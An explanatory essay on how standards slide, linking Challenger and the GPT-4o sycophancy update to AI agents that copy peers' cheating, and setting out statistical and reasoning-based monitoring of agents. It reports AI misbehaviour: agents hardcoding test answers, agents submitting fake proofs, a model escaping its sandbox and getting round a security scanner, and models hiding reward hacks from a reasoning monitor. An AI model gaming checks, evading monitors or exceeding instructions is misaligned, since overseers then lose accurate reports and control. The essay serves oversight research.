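The history of the seals includes something close to a comfort choice. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, dropped its first joint design with NASA's agreement. There were two sensible reasons for this. The first design needed pins that would have popped out under load, and the new one made the rocket much easier to assemble.

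Under the new design, hot gas should not have eroded the O-rings. When engineers found erosion after some flights, they looked for the cause, made a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and flew again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. The Presidential Commission found that from December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight on which a secondary ring had eroded too, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches. The booster's project manager then waived it for one flight after another.

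On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying because freezing weather was forecast, and managers overruled them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the burden of proof had reversed by then. NASA had once required its engineers to show that a flight was safe, but anyone who wanted to stop this one had to show that it was unsafe. No shuttle had launched in such cold before, so the engineers had little data to support their case.

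The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation break one of its norms, nothing terrible happens, and they come to treat the breach as normal. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that NASA's managers followed every prescribed procedure as they found and fixed one problem after another, until accepting failure was routine. She rejects the idea that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The preface to the 2015 edition describes a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, so NASA repeated the pattern despite a famous example in its own history.

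This meets the conditions for a slide. Each launch went only a little beyond what NASA had already accepted, each passed the review required at the time, and the designers would presumably have refused at the start to fly people on a rocket whose seals regularly burned. The standard loosened because NASA judged each flight against earlier ones. The outcome also resembles reward capture, because NASA used safe returns to judge whether the rocket was sound and trusted them even when the seals showed damage.

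The physicist Richard Feynman, in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

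0.99²⁴ ≈ 79 per cent.

If the managers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100 per cent. Such a record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers', so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. On its own, it could rule out only a risk above about 12 per cent a flight, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The erosion, meanwhile, was evidence that the engineers did not fully understand the joint.

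Barkett and colleagues find a similar pattern at Boeing. The company added software to the 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The software caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a milder case, but the company described its decisions in unusual detail. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

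The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a risk with a friendly chatbot because its appeal can fade even as users grow more attached to it. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company usually tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and tests the result before release. This update combined many such adjustments, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

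Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Fresh data keeps answers current, and memory lets the model use what a user has told it before. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

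An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose an honest answer scores 80 on the main reward signal and 50 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 60 and 80. All the weight starts on the main signal, and each of three changes moves 15 per cent of the total to the others. The honest answer still scores higher after any one change, by 75.5 to 63, and after any two, by 71 to 66. After all three, the flattering answer scores higher, by 69 to 66.5. The third change therefore makes training steadily encourage flattery instead of discouraging it. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found no problem.

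OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests for the combined model tracked it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared the model with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

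This case fits accumulation best of the three routes to a slide, because the standard stayed the same. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy both before and after the update, and the company objected once it saw the combined effect of the changes. At NASA the standard changed, so people there had much less reason to object. Reinforcement also played a part at OpenAI, because training on the new mix of rewards made the model flatter people. The decision to release the update was a small case of reward capture, because it put users' approval ahead of the helpfulness that approval was meant to measure.

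However, the update was less gradual than most slides. All the changes reached users within two days, so anyone could compare the new ChatGPT with the previous week's. If OpenAI had spread the changes over the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o since May 2024, each version would have seemed only slightly more agreeable than the last, and users might have complained much later.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on testers' judgement alone if necessary, even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.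 These measures address the specific failure well, but they depend on the company being willing to delay a popular product because a few experienced people feel uneasy about it.

### Agents that learn from their colleagues

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others get away with. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether this changes their conduct, using 420 teams of three agents running on seven models. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions correctly implied that 1900 was not a leap year, but the test required it to be one. An agent could pass all five only by cheating. The researchers also told each agent that it had already failed three times and that the team lead had criticised its work.

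The researchers controlled a fourth teammate, which then did one of three things. It said that it had written in the expected answer and that everyone did this with broken tests, said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
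| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The cheating teammate raised the overall cheating rate by only 3 percentage points, mostly because of DeepSeek. The honest teammate lowered it by 7 points. Neither teammate could much change the rate for models that always or never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually written in the expected answer before the teammate posted anything, and it never read the message.

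The justification spread too. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent of those that had heard from a cheating teammate called cheating normal or common practice in their own words, compared with 3.4 per cent of those with a silent teammate. Some called it "the team norm", although their only evidence was one message. For DeepSeek, the figures were 36 per cent (21 of 59) and 2 per cent (1 of 47). The message led about 12 more DeepSeek agents to cheat, so at least 9 of the 21 that gave this excuse would probably have cheated anyway. The message therefore seems to have changed how agents judged cheating as well as how many cheated. The size of the effect is less certain, because a human coder and the AI judges agreed only moderately on what counted as a claim that cheating was normal.

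In a separate study, reported in late November 2026, 94 per cent of agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Newsroom America attributed the figures to Harvard-affiliated research, and they match the preprint by Vaid, of Harvard Business School, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The programming problems again contained one faulty test, but the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected.

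The 94 and 4 per cent figures seem to come from teams that filled the record with their own work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. Vaid's controlled comparisons are better evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for one OpenAI model, from 17 to 58 per cent for another and from 9 to 86 per cent for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

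An accepted cheat could spread because it gives permission or because it shows how to cheat. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only the label. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. If a supervisor marks a cheat as rejected but leaves the code on display, agents can still learn from it how to cheat.

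Acceptance also made cheating harder to stop. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled accepted. An automatic check that passes a bad solution can therefore influence a team's standard more than a colleague who objects to it. The promise of acceptance alone was enough to start some agents cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw only an empty record.

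These changes mostly ended with the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. But the lowered standard would outlast the conversation if a developer trained later models on the accepted work.

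People can also miss a change like this because nobody reads the complaints. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems, and one of them found a way to get fake proofs accepted. According to tbreak, accepted files went into a shared library, where other agents worked out the trick from them, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems with fake proofs. About 14 per cent of the agents cheated and 24 per cent objected. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that some objectors filed complaints through a channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run.

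### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI development as a whole is following the same path as NASA before the Challenger disaster. They point to four conditions. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Companies take each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers. And outside oversight is weak, because companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

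These conditions are real, but they don't show that standards are slipping. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators do after disasters. The cases can therefore show how normalisation works but not how often it ends badly, as Barkett and colleagues accept. The GPT-4o episode only partly fits the argument. The decision-makers gave the testers' doubts too little weight, but the doubts did reach them, and the company reversed its decision within days.

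Relaxing a standard can also be the right response to experience. A doctor who prescribes a new drug may test the patient's blood every week, then every three months after a year of normal results, because she has learned that the drug is safe for this patient and that he no longer needs weekly tests. Barkett and colleagues concede that safety researchers' resignations and revisions to companies' safety policies could equally be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions.

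To tell learning from normalised deviance, they suggest looking at what each revision follows. Companies that are learning should change their policies after new safety information, while those that are normalising deviance should loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Researchers could test this with the published histories of the policies. This would be difficult because a new model often brings safety results and competitive pressure in the same week, and companies choose which results to publish. Counting the times a company tightened its rules would also help, because a company that is learning should tighten them after bad news about as readily as it relaxes them after good news.

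A second test is whether the good experience could have revealed the problem. The doctor's blood tests would show liver damage long before the patient felt ill, but a shuttle's safe return couldn't show how close a seal had come to failing. Millions of trouble-free conversations with an AI model are good evidence about common faults in conversation, but they reveal little about what the model does when it works alone for a week with access to a company's systems. Even where the experience is relevant, it takes about 3,000 uneventful trials to show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, and a more capable model may need a new set of trials.

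It also matters how people respond to evidence that they are wrong. NASA's designers had expected no erosion, so the first eroded seal should have lowered everyone's confidence. Instead, confidence rose with every flight that survived some erosion. Before relaxing a rule, an organisation can guard against this by writing down which result would make it restore the rule. OpenAI did more to learn from a bad result in 2025, when it responded by making its release rules stricter. A harder test of those rules would be an update that users love and a few expert testers distrust, just after a competitor has released something better.

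## Which monitoring would catch a slide?

A supervisor can judge every step correctly and still approve a slide. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for routine programming. Each week, an engineer picks 100 finished jobs at random and checks whether the software does what the customer wanted. Normally about 80 pass. Then the agent starts cutting corners, rarely at first, and the average falls by a fifth of a job per week. The engineer is right not to stop the agent over such a small drop, since chance alone moves the weekly count by about 4. But after a year, only about 70 jobs in 100 pass.

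The information she needed to catch this was in her records all along, but she missed it because each week she asked only whether that week's change was acceptable.

### Four detectors on one decline

The standard deviation, a measure of chance variation, is 4 jobs here, so the agent's work gets worse by 0.05 standard deviations a week.

If the engineer compares each week with the one before, the expected difference is always 0.05 standard deviations. A rolling baseline of the previous four weeks hardly helps. Those weeks were better than the current one by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, or 0.125 on average, and the gap will still be 0.125 in week 100. Against a fixed baseline of 80 jobs in 100, the gap keeps growing. It reaches 3 standard deviations, a common alarm limit, in week 60, when only 68 jobs in 100 pass.

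The engineer can get an earlier warning by adding up small pieces of evidence. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, explains the standard way to do this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. If xₙ is how much worse week n is than the fixed baseline, in standard deviations, the running total is

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k),

and the alarm goes off when Cₙ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the total down in normal weeks, which would otherwise let it wander further and further from zero by chance. The total also never drops below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later decline.

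Take k = 0.25 and h = 8. In jobs, this means adding up each week's shortfall beyond one job and raising the alarm when the total passes 32. Ignoring noise, the first week to add anything is week 6, which adds 0.05. Week 7 adds 0.10, week 8 adds 0.15, and after m such weeks the total is

0.05 × m(m + 1)/2.

This passes 8 when m is 18, in week 23. About 75 jobs in 100 still pass at that point.

An early alarm is worth little if the detector also goes off constantly when nothing is wrong. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average time between false alarms:

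(eᵃ − a − 1)/(2k²), where a = 2k(h + 1.166).

With the engineer's settings, a is 4.583 and the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 738 weeks on average, or 14 years. A normal week has a 0.135 per cent chance of crossing the 3-deviation limit, which means a false alarm every 741 weeks on average. So the CUSUM warns earlier with almost the same false-alarm rate.

### What noise does

Real weekly counts are noisy, so the fixed baseline usually catches a slide sooner than the figure of 60 weeks suggests. One unlucky week will usually cross the limit before the average reaches it. In the table, each detector's limit gives a false alarm about once in 740 weeks if the agent's work stays the same.

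| Detector | Average change it measures | Alarm if there were no noise | Alarm with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | always 0.05 | never | about once in 660 weeks |
| Previous four weeks | always 0.125 | never | about once in 515 weeks |
| Fixed baseline | 0.05 more each week | week 60 | half the time by week 31 |
| CUSUM | a growing total | week 23 | half the time by about week 20 |

The CUSUM's advantage over single readings is therefore about 11 weeks, not 37. The choice of baseline matters far more than the choice between a CUSUM and single readings. During a slide, the first two detectors go off only slightly more often than they would by chance. Using a CUSUM wouldn't fix a rolling baseline either. If the engineer recalculated the baseline from the previous four weeks, the average excess would be 0.125 a week, below the allowance of 0.25, so the slide would never produce a steadily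 growing total.

If she lowered the threshold to h = 5.6, the noise-free alarm would come in week 20 instead of week 23, but false alarms would come every 200 weeks on average instead of every 738. That is a poor trade for one agent. It is worse for a company that watches 100 measures at once, which would average a false alarm every two weeks instead of every seven. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that, for the simple limit, the standard deviation of the time to a false alarm is about as large as the average. An early false alarm therefore doesn't prove that somebody set the detector wrongly.

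The best allowance for catching a sudden, lasting shift is half the size of that shift, so 0.25 is ideal for a sudden loss of 0.5. A slide has no single size, so the software package described by Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, calculates separate figures for steady drifts. The simple limit catches big jumps sooner. If the agent's work suddenly got worse by 4 standard deviations, the limit would probably catch it in the first week, while the CUSUM would usually take about three weeks. Bourazas notes that people often run both.

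All these figures assume that one week's luck doesn't carry over to the next. It often does, for example when a customer with unusually hard jobs stays for a month. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations, and shows that it gives one every 38 if half of each deviation carries over. The usual remedy is to predict each week's result from the previous week's and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This delays the alarm, because each prediction already includes part of the decline. If half carries over, the engineer's noise-free alarm would move from week 23 to week 31. She must also fit the prediction to data from before the slide, because refitting it every month would gradually build the decline into the predictions.

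The baseline also needs a long record. A four-week average is typically off by half a standard deviation, which is twice the allowance. An error that large could set off a false alarm within months or delay a true one. With a year of data, the typical error is 0.14 standard deviations.

When the alarm goes off, the CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the trouble, which is the first week after the total last stood at zero. In Bourazas's worked example, the average shifts at the eleventh sample, by too little for any single sample to cross the usual limit. The CUSUM goes off at the thirteenth, helped by some high readings, and dates the change to the eighth, three samples too early. That is close enough to help someone looking for the decision that started a slide.

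### A check the reward can't reach

None of this works if the engineer feeds the CUSUM the wrong measure. Suppose she used the share of jobs that pass the agent's automated tests. If the agent had learned to cheat on the tests, the figure would rise as the work got worse. Khalifa and colleagues could tell that their models were cheating only because they checked each puzzle separately from the test that earned the reward.

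The agent must not be able to alter the check, and nobody should use the results to reward the agent. A company can easily break the second condition for good reasons. Once it has an accurate measure of quality, training the next model on that measure seems sensible, as does paying staff bonuses for improving it. The check then becomes a reward signal with its own flaws, and the company needs another check to detect them. The company can limit this problem by training on some kinds of check and keeping others only for monitoring.

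The gap between the reward and the check can be more informative than either alone. If test passes and customer success both fall, the jobs may have become harder. If test passes rise from 90 to 95 per cent while customer success falls from 80 to 75, the agent is probably getting better at passing tests and worse at the job, which is a sign of reward capture.

Independent checks cost money, because a person usually has to do them. How many to do depends partly on how much an earlier warning is worth. If the engineer checked 400 jobs a week instead of 100, chance variation would halve, the same decline would be 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the noise-free alarm would come in week 15. For rare faults, such as an agent deleting files it shouldn't, she should add up incidents instead of quality scores. Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for such counts.

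### Whole histories

Some slides take place within a single job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a security barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. A test that stopped after half an hour would have shown the model struggling with the barrier but not getting past it.

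Short tests also give rare misbehaviour fewer chances to appear. If, for example, each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, the problem would appear in about 2 per cent of 20-action tests but about 86 per cent of 2,000-action jobs.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor should check what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads a session's whole history and can stop the session.

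OpenAI then replayed a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the failures in the replayed jobs and had used them to improve the safeguards, so the replay can't show how well the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

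OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training this ability kept the new model aligned for longer. This may be the account's most useful finding about slides, because an instruction given at the start of a job is a fixed baseline. A model that has forgotten it can compare its next step only with its recent ones.

A monitor that reads one session at a time can miss a slide that happens over a hundred sessions. For example, an agent might ask for slightly wider permissions each week, with a good reason every time. To catch this, someone has to keep a record across sessions and compare the agent's current permissions with the ones it started with.

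### Exits and outsiders

Tracking how often a chooser uses an exit can reveal a slide even when nobody has a good measure of quality. The woman with the wristband might take it off every Sunday for the first few months and then stop. She may have an excuse for each Sunday she keeps it on, but those Sundays are easy to count.

In their second gambling game, Lee and colleagues recorded whether a model took the safe exit and whether it raised its own target. Counting only targets stated outright, the model raised its target in almost no games normally, and in 25 to 37 per cent of games when the instructions asked for a target. Both measures are easy to record, and neither requires knowing the model's goals. But a model that stays isn't necessarily sliding, since most work is worth finishing. The warning sign is that it stays in a situation where it used to leave, or has moved the point at which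 it said it would leave.

People must also be able to opt out without a penalty. If the woman would lose her place in an office step-counting contest by opting out, wearing the wristband on Sundays shows little about how she feels about walking.

Someone who has seen only the start and the end can judge the total change better than a supervisor who has approved every step. The company could pair 100 old jobs with 100 recent ones of the same kind, remove the dates, and ask an outsider which job in each pair better serves the customer. If the quality hadn't changed, she would prefer the old job in about 50 pairs, and there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of her preferring it in 60 or more.

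Developers can keep a copy of an early version of a model, describe to it what the current version does, and ask whether it would have agreed to that. Doctors and friends have no earlier copy of the woman who bought the wristband to ask, although a letter she wrote to herself that week would help. The early model's answer is evidence about the change, but it shouldn't be a veto, because the early version may have been wrong.

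### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can spot a plan to cheat before the model carries it out, and can understand an action that looks odd by itself. The model that worked around OpenAI's scanner wrote that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

Penalising a model whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat may teach it to conceal its cheating rather than stop. Deng and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) for this risk. Google later trained a model in a similar way by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the process that penalised shortcuts could also see the model's written reasoning.

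According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent during training. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though it is only one comparison between small runs.

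Suppose that hacking rose by 26 per cent, from 100 hacks at the start to 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, and about 80 of the later 126. Someone who relied on that reasoning would report that hacking had fallen by a tenth, and someone who only counted hacking terms would report that it had fallen by more than half.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. More generally, any check's readings stay informative only as long as the learner gains nothing by changing them.

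Avoiding the penalty doesn't solve every problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A model may also do less of its thinking in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. A monitor that reads text can't check what a model computes that way.

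Slides are also hard to catch because the reasoning can be honest and still look harmless. The woman sincerely believes that a walk is exercise too. A monitor that judged each of her reasons separately would make the same mistake as the engineer who judged each week separately. It would do better to count how often each reason appears. Suppose a coding model calls a test "probably out of date" in 2 per cent of jobs in January and 9 per cent in June. Either the tests have aged or the model has learned an excuse that works. An engineer can find out which by checking a sample of the tests.

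### Reading its internal states

A monitor can also read the numbers inside a model as it makes a decision, so it doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. Lee and colleagues tried this with the two open models in their gambling study, using a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features. They looked for combinations of features that predicted risky habits, such as betting more after a loss. They removed the effects of the balance and the round number, and tested the predictions on games that the tool hadn't been fitted to. The model's state at the moment it chose still partly predicted the risky habits.

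However, the combinations that worked in one game were of little use in another, and the habit that was easiest to read also varied between games. A developer would therefore have to fit a new readout for each kind of task, and would already need examples of the behaviour to do so. The readout is also only a correlation. When Lee and colleagues changed the features behind it, the bets stayed the same, although adding a different pattern built from the model's own high-stakes rounds did change them.

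Internal readouts are harder to rely on for catching slides in training, because each update changes the model's internal numbers. A readout fitted in January may be less accurate by June. If the developer refits it every month, using whatever counts as risky that month, it becomes another rolling baseline. One remedy is to refit the readout to the same labelled examples each time. For now, the safest use of a readout is to choose which jobs a person should check, since a mistake then only wastes some of that person's time.

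Forecasts like those from Deng and colleagues' SimHack could similarly help a developer decide when in a training run to look most closely.

### Deciding the response in advance

When the alarm goes off in week 23, the engineer will have plenty of reasons not to act. Perhaps the customers have become fussier, the agent's work is only slightly worse than last month's, everyone has got used to it, and a pause would delay two projects. All of this may be true. But if she waits until then to decide what to do, she will be using a standard that the slide has already lowered, much as NASA's managers did when they waived their own launch constraint for one flight after another.

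She can avoid this by writing down the response before she switches the detector on. For example, the plan might be that after an alarm the agent gets no new permissions, an outsider compares its old work with its recent work, and the company goes back to the earlier version within two weeks unless the outsider finds a harmless cause. Anyone who wants to keep the current version then has the burden of proof. Writing the response down also makes it obvious when someone has skipped it.

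The company's response to an alarm should do little harm if the alarm is false. Suppose that 10 in every 100 agents go into a slide in a given year and the CUSUM catches them all. With a false alarm every 738 weeks, about 6 of the other 90 will also set off the alarm, so about six alarms in ten are real. With the lower threshold, about 21 of the 90 will, so only about one alarm in three is real. At those odds, it is reasonable to pause and review the agent, but not to scrap it permanently. If scrapping were the rule, people would soon find reasons to ignore the alarm.

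OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is sensible for a single mistake, because the user usually knows the job best. It is weaker against a slide, because the same user has probably approved the earlier steps and wants the result. OpenAI also says it has kept tuning the monitor to interrupt people less often without weakening the safeguards. This tuning could become a slide too, since each adjustment removes a few annoying alarms and seems harmless. To prevent this, a company could keep a fixed set of known bad cases and require every new setting to catch at least as many of them as the first one did.

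### Firm rules or judgment?

A developer can also try to make a model resist slides through the guidelines it is trained to follow. Two recent sets of guidelines give somewhat different weight to rules and judgment.

Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values without detecting it.

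OpenAI has moved towards relying on models' judgment, arguing that more capable models need it where instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required models to settle conflicts between goals by a clearly defined chain of command. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight, but within those limits the model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

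The case for firm rules is strongest where small steps would change how later ones are judged, as Gandhi's pills did. The rule "Never edit the code that scores you" keeps the same meaning over time. As with a Schelling fence, the model also doesn't have to reargue the rule at every step. A monitor can check such a rule easily, because finding one breach is enough.

But no list of forbidden actions would have stopped the woman from swapping her swim for a walk, because sensible rules have to allow most of the steps in a slide. A rule can even make matters worse if the model treats everything the rule doesn't forbid as acceptable. A person or model using judgment can consider where the whole series of steps is leading, which is what OpenAI wants its monitor to do. They can also recognize when a rule no longer fits. For example, an agent that must always ask before deleting a file will be safe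 but useless for clearing out ten thousand temporary files.

The two companies each use both methods, so they disagree less than this contrast suggests. Firm rules are probably most useful for protecting the monitoring itself. A model should never alter its reward, switch off a check, reset its own baseline or hide its history from the people who oversee it, however good the reason seems. If a model follows these rules, its mistakes of judgment elsewhere will leave a record that someone can find. Without that record, nobody else could tell when the model's judgment had started to fail, so even excellent judgment would offer little protection.

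Neither document shows how its model behaves in practice. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on firm rules and another on explained values, then having both work for months under the same steady temptation and the same independent check. Nobody seems to have done this experiment.

### A slide or a change of mind?

All these detectors measure change, but they can't show whether a change is good or bad. For example, the agent's customers might decide they want quick prototypes instead of polished software. The engineer's check, based on what customers wanted last year, would then show a steady decline, and the CUSUM would go off in about the same week as it would for an agent that was cutting corners.

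Checking whether the goal or the behaviour changed first can help catch a slide. If the customers asked for prototypes in March and the agent's work changed in April, the change is probably legitimate. If the work changed in March and the company rewrote its quality standard in June to match, the slide may have led to the new standard. This test is easy to apply to companies, which keep minutes, but harder with people, who often discover what they want by doing it. Many people, for example, took up running for their health and only later found that they loved it.

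Another test is to remove the signal for a while. If the woman stops wearing her wristband for a month and goes back to swimming, she was walking for the count. If she keeps walking, she may have come to like it, or she may have formed a habit. People can return to a drug months after withdrawal has ended, so behaviour that outlasts a reward doesn't prove that someone endorses it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to tell it that nobody will score the task and see whether it behaves differently. The result is informative only if the model treats that statement as true.

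Another check is to ask the chooser, both before and after the change, whether they endorse it. If both versions know the full path and agree, there is little left to object to. Cases where they disagree are harder. Most people would side with Bob as he was before the conspiracy videos, but with Charlie as he would be after therapy. The size, speed and direction of the change don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to judge which version sees his situation more clearly, and that person's own standards may have shifted too.

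A company has to make decisions before philosophers settle this. It can change its baseline when it has good reason, provided that someone other than the agent makes the decision openly and keeps the old baseline on file. Otherwise, the baselines themselves can slide. If the engineer resets the baseline to the new level each time the CUSUM goes off, she will accept a loss of about 4.6 jobs every 23 weeks. Each reset will look reasonable, but after five of them, a little over two years later, only 57 jobs in 100 will do what the customer wanted, and the running total will be back at zero.
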